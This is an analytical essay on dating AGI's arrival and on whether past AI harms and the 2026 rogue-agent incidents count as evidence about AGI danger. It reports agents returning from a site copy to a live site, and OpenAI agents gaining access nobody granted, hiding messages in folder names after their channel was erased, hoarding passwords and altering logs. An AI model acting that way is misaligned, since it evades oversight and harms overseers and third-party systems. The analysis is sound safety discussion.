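Most positions on when AGI arrived fall into four groups. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived by 2023. The forum post *AGI is Here* dated it to early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were new. Brockman and Huang announced it in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Hassabis says it does not exist yet.

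Only a case from the autumn of 2026 could count under the September date. In one such case, about 40 AI agents started probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, on 20 October for administrators' passwords and other confidential data. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the research company Trajectory Labs had told the agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and got back to the real one.

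The table shows whether this case and five others count under each of the four dates. A case counts if the system involved was roughly as capable as the models people were calling AGI on that date. The three deaths are the subject of lawsuits, and no court is known to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused them.

| Case | System | 2022–23 | Early 2026 | September 2026 | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
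| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | GPT-4o | Counts | No | No | No |
| Sexual images on X, from December 2025 | Grok | Counts | No | No | No |
| Death of Bowen Wan, February 2026 | GPT-4o | Counts | No | No | No |
| Death of Mathias Habib, April 2026 | ChatGPT, version unclear | Counts | Possibly | No | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Counts | Counts | No | No |
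| Probing of Epoch AI, October 2026 | Reportedly Gemini 4 Argon | Counts | Counts | Possibly | No |
| **Cases that count** | | **6** | **2 or 3** | **0 or 1** | **0** |

The date of a harm doesn't always show which model was involved. Wan died in the month Opus 4.6 came out, but IBTimes UK reports that her parents' complaint concerns GPT-4o, which was then nearly two years old. Her death is therefore evidence about AGI only for someone who thinks GPT-4o already qualified. In the Epoch AI case, Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

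A stricter definition of AGI dates its arrival later, which excludes the worst harms first. If AGI arrived in early 2026, the deaths and the millions of images are mostly excluded, leaving a set of computer intrusions that did limited damage. If it arrived in September 2026, the record is almost clean but covers only three months, and some harms from those months may still be secret. IT Brew reports a median delay of 70 days in disclosing rogue-agent cases. With that delay, half of the incidents that began on the day of Astra's release would still have been undisclosed in mid-November.

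If AGI does not exist yet, there is no direct evidence about its dangers, because the lawsuits, the break-ins and the years without a catastrophe all involve weaker systems.

### Would narrow AI have done the same?

A case that meets the date requirement can still be poor evidence about general intelligence, because a single-purpose system might have caused the same harm. Two well-documented cases from before ChatGPT involved single-purpose systems.

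On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the official accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she was crossing.

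About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that she was in the car's path. It then held off braking for a second because Uber had built in a delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it.

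Broader knowledge would probably have made Uber's self-driving car safer. Almost any adult knows that people cross roads where they shouldn't, but Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to investigators' documents reported by Fortune (2019).

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal harmed far more people. In 2013 the tax office introduced an algorithm that gave each childcare-benefit application a risk score, with higher scores for applicants without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that a civil servant reviewed each flagged case but received no explanation of the score. The tax office stopped parents' benefits, demanded large repayments and falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned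 over the scandal in January 2021, and the country's data protection authority has found the tax office's approach unlawful and discriminatory, DutchNews.nl (2024) reports.

The algorithm caused only part of this. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small but important aspect of the scandal. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes a mother who received her repayment demand in 2012, a year before the authority introduced the algorithm. A crude score did so much damage because officials attached severe penalties to it and gave parents no way to find out what they had done wrong.

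Neither system could write a sentence or plan a journey, yet one contributed to a death and the other to the ruin of many families. That is more harm than anyone has shown the runaway agents of 2026 caused. How much power people give a system, and how well they supervise it, can matter more than its intelligence.

### Where breadth of ability mattered

Grok's wide range of abilities made little difference to the sexual images it produced, because a program that could only alter photographs could have made them too. The scale of the harm came mainly from X, which gave a huge number of people the feature and displayed the results in public.

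Breadth probably mattered more in the suicide cases. Adam Raine had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Mathias Habib's parents say that for almost three years he asked it only occasional questions about subjects such as homework, cameras and hiking routes. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that a question about Stoicism in January 2026 led to three months of conversations in which ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. A program that only taught algebra could not have moved from homework to such a conversation. These cases required a wide range of topics more than great ability, and even Eliza convinced some users that it understood them.

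The break-in at the Medicare statistics site is the clearest case in which the breadth of an AI's abilities mattered. OpenAI's agent was doing ordinary research on medical spending, and when the site blocked it, it was also able to hack its way in. A program built only for research would have stopped, and one built only for hacking would not have been doing the research.

A much older and narrower system had the same basic fault as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI system from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game. It learned to collect points by hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. The system did no harm because it could only steer a boat on a screen.

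The agents of July 2026 could do much more to affect their scores. They read the research paper describing their test, found leaked passwords on the internet and exploited software flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI rebuilt the shared software they had been using as a message board, which erased their messages, but by 8 July they were communicating again by hiding messages in folder names. An ordinary computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, can do far more damage than they did, but it can't invent a new method when someone fixes the flaw it was written to exploit.

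The agents needed breadth only within computing, though. They did not have to understand a film or learn a trade, so a system could do what they did and still fall well short of most definitions of AGI. An editorial in Transformer makes a similar argument about danger in general. It argues that a malicious biologist would need only a model that was very good at biology, not AGI, to develop a new weapon. It predicts that, because AI's abilities are so uneven, the first dangers to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre at everything else.

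This seems right in principle, but the 2025 biology trial shows that the dangerous ability can include more than it seems to. The beginners also needed practical skill and good judgment about the models' mistakes. Experts already have both, so the trial is not evidence against Transformer's example.

Transformer makes an exception for loss of control, which it says depends on AGI. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped supervision for days, and most people who deny that Astra is AGI would also deny that those agents were. This counts against the exception, at least for small losses of control. An escape that people could never reverse may still require AGI, because the AI would have to withstand everything people did to stop it.

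### "AGI exists and we are still alive"

People have also used the absence of catastrophe as evidence. One such argument dates from soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and it has three premises:

1. By a neutral measure, AI has already reached or passed the human level.
2. People feared that AI would become catastrophically dangerous at about that level, for example because it would start to plan or to reflect on its own values.
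3. No catastrophe has happened.

So anyone who had this fear should now be less afraid. The reasoning is sound for that fear, and it isn't meant to address other reasons for being afraid.

The case for the first premise starts from the fact that developers train language models to predict the next word of a text. Training gives every word equal weight, including the dull ones, while people test models mostly on facts and problems they find important. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, predicted the next word of ordinary text better than people did. Human tests may therefore miss much of what a model can do.

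But a system can be superhuman at predicting words without having general intelligence. GPT-4 scored low on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of human abilities, which suggests that it was human-level only by a lenient definition. The systems with a better claim to being human-level have existed only for months.

The second premise is true of some people and false of others. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* reports that some of its signatories thought AGI threatened humanity's existence and that ChatGPT was uncomfortably close to AGI. If AGI did arrive that year, the argument counts somewhat against them. It doesn't count against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety researcher, because his prediction soon afterwards that everyone would die was about "superhumanly smart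 AI", which GPT-4 was not. Some people use "AGI" to mean a machine capable of wiping out humanity, and GPT-4 was plainly not AGI by that definition.

The main reply to the argument is that the disasters people fear depend on particular abilities, whatever we call a system that has them. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, which is sceptical of such disasters, lists several conditions that most of the scenarios require: superintelligence has to be possible, escape human control, act on its own and decide to destroy humanity. If all these conditions are necessary, a system that meets only one or two of them will not cause the disaster, and the fact that it hasn't is no evidence about a system that meets them all.

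Killing everyone would probably require even more. Ajeya Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would first have to be able to keep themselves running without people, or they would destroy themselves too. She adds that they might take control of the world well before that, while people still did the physical work.

Sustained independent action is probably the most important of the missing abilities. An AI system trying to gain control would have to pursue a plan for weeks or months, remember what it had done and recover when something went wrong. Individual models are still poor at this, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face partly made up for it by working together. OpenAI found that its agents' unauthorised communication often began when one agent left itself a note as a memory aid and others found it. Hundreds of agents then continued one another's work for days.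 AI systems might therefore become capable of sustained independent action sooner than tests of single models suggest.

Anyone can also use this reply to explain away any number of safe years. If nothing goes wrong by 2030, a worried person can say that AI still lacks some ability. The solution is to name the ability in advance. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends that people who expect a sudden change stop saying "AGI" and name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a person.

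### What a safe period can show

A simple calculation shows how much a period without a catastrophe should change someone's mind. Suppose the person begins with equal odds on two hypotheses. According to the first, crossing the AGI threshold brings a 50% chance of disaster every year. According to the second, disaster needs further abilities that no system has yet, so the chance is zero for now. After t safe years, the probability of the first hypothesis is

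P = 0.5ᵗ / (0.5ᵗ + 1)

because a safe period of that length had a probability of 0.5ᵗ if the first hypothesis is true and of 1 if the second is.

| When AGI arrived | Safe period by December 2026 | Probability of the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 4 years | 6% |
| December 2023 | 3 years | 11% |
| February 2026 | 10 months | 36% |
| September 2026 | 3 months | 46% |
| Not yet | None | 50% |

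Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 has good reason to drop the first hypothesis. The record so far provides very little evidence about that hypothesis to someone who dates AGI to Astra's release, and none to someone who thinks it hasn't arrived.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 50% yearly chance of disaster. If crossing the threshold brought a 5% yearly chance instead, three safe years would lower the probability of the first hypothesis only from 50% to 46%. Many people who worry about AI have a lower yearly chance in mind. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, and three safe years at that rate would lower the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 49%.

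The second hypothesis becomes more probable in every row with a safe period, but the calculation doesn't test it. Testing it would require observing AI with the further abilities. If such AI would also bring a 50% yearly chance of disaster, the person should expect a 50% chance of disaster in the first year after the abilities arrive, whichever hypothesis is true. The three safe years don't change that forecast. They are a reason to worry less about systems like the current ones, but not about later ones.

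Treating our own survival as evidence also raises a philosophical problem, because nobody would be left to record our extinction. Counting disasters that would leave many survivors, such as a pandemic or a long power failure, mostly avoids this problem.

Both hypotheses assume that some level of ability brings sudden danger. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, or how much it can change the world around it. People decide how much power a system gets by controlling what it can access and whether someone has to approve its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have strong commercial reasons not to use AI without proper supervision. If they are right, there was no reason to expect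 a disaster on the day AGI arrived.

Unauthorised behaviour by AI predates the models that people now call AGI. In December 2025, according to Hindustan Times, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

But the agents of July 2026 are a problem for the distinction between capability and power, because they used their capability to get power that nobody had given them. OpenAI had not enabled internet access for them, but they obtained it and then gained administrators' rights on other companies' machines. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had designed the environment badly, since the shared software was connected to the internet. Still, a more capable system can find more of the mistakes in its environment, so it is harder to keep power from it.

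### Are the incidents of 2026 warnings?

Many people draw the opposite lesson, and see the incidents of 2026 as a warning of worse to come. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, uses the same term in *'Warning shots' for AI*. The organisation has considered loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and it describes the attack as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that a person who did the same things would have committed a serious felony.

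80,000 Hours concedes that neither this attack nor the later incidents caused major damage. It argues that the agents could have chosen a more important target with weaker security, such as a hospital or a bank, and that developers have already trained much more capable systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that similar events could easily happen in financial markets. Hindustan Times notes that his example is hypothetical, but adds that several American banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access.

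The agents were caught and did limited damage, which weakens this view. If a dangerous technology causes only small accidents, the safeguards around it may be working. How reassuring this is depends on why the agents stopped. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. But most of the agents had stopped suddenly at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and according to 80,000 Hours nobody knows why.

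OpenAI was slower to notice the hack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that the company noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when agents in a separate test took over one of its computing clusters using keys that the first group had left behind. Hugging Face's defences therefore worked reasonably well, but OpenAI's mostly did not.

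The limited damage may also reflect the agents' goal. They were trying to get a good score, and destroying files or stealing money would not have helped. This is evidence against the idea that any AI agent that escapes will immediately try to do as much harm as it can, but it is weaker evidence about agents with other goals. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Safety researchers have long worried about this kind of behaviour, because access and resources help with almost any goal.

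The Uber crash shows why small accidents can be a poor guide to how dangerous something is. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. Most were minor rear-end collisions, and in another incident a car drove into a post in a bicycle lane. In February 2018, anyone who judged the cars by the damage so far would have concluded that they were fairly safe.

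This comparison is biased because it starts from a disaster and looks back for warnings. Many technologies have minor accidents for years without ever having a major one. An accident is a useful warning if a small change in the circumstances would have made it much worse. Driving into a post is a useful warning because a cyclist could have been there instead, but a gentle rear-end collision is much less useful. The Hugging Face attack is also a useful warning, because the same agents using the same methods could have done serious harm to a different target.

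Counts of incidents add little to the case for alarm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, a little above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. That is about 340 in a month, whereas Manifold Security found only 59 in more than a year, so the two must be counting very different things. The Hugging Face attack also became public during those 30 days, which presumably led people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

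In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future says its greater concern about the attack is that OpenAI did not watch its agents closely enough or prepare for them to misbehave. Better supervision might have prevented the attack and the two older cases, in which failures of supervision were also central. Uber's operator was looking at her phone, and Dutch officials could not see why the algorithm had flagged a family.

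A system that can interfere with its supervision is harder to supervise. Uber's car recorded its mistakes accurately, and investigators could reconstruct them to a fraction of a second. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter the logs of their actions, and partly succeeded.
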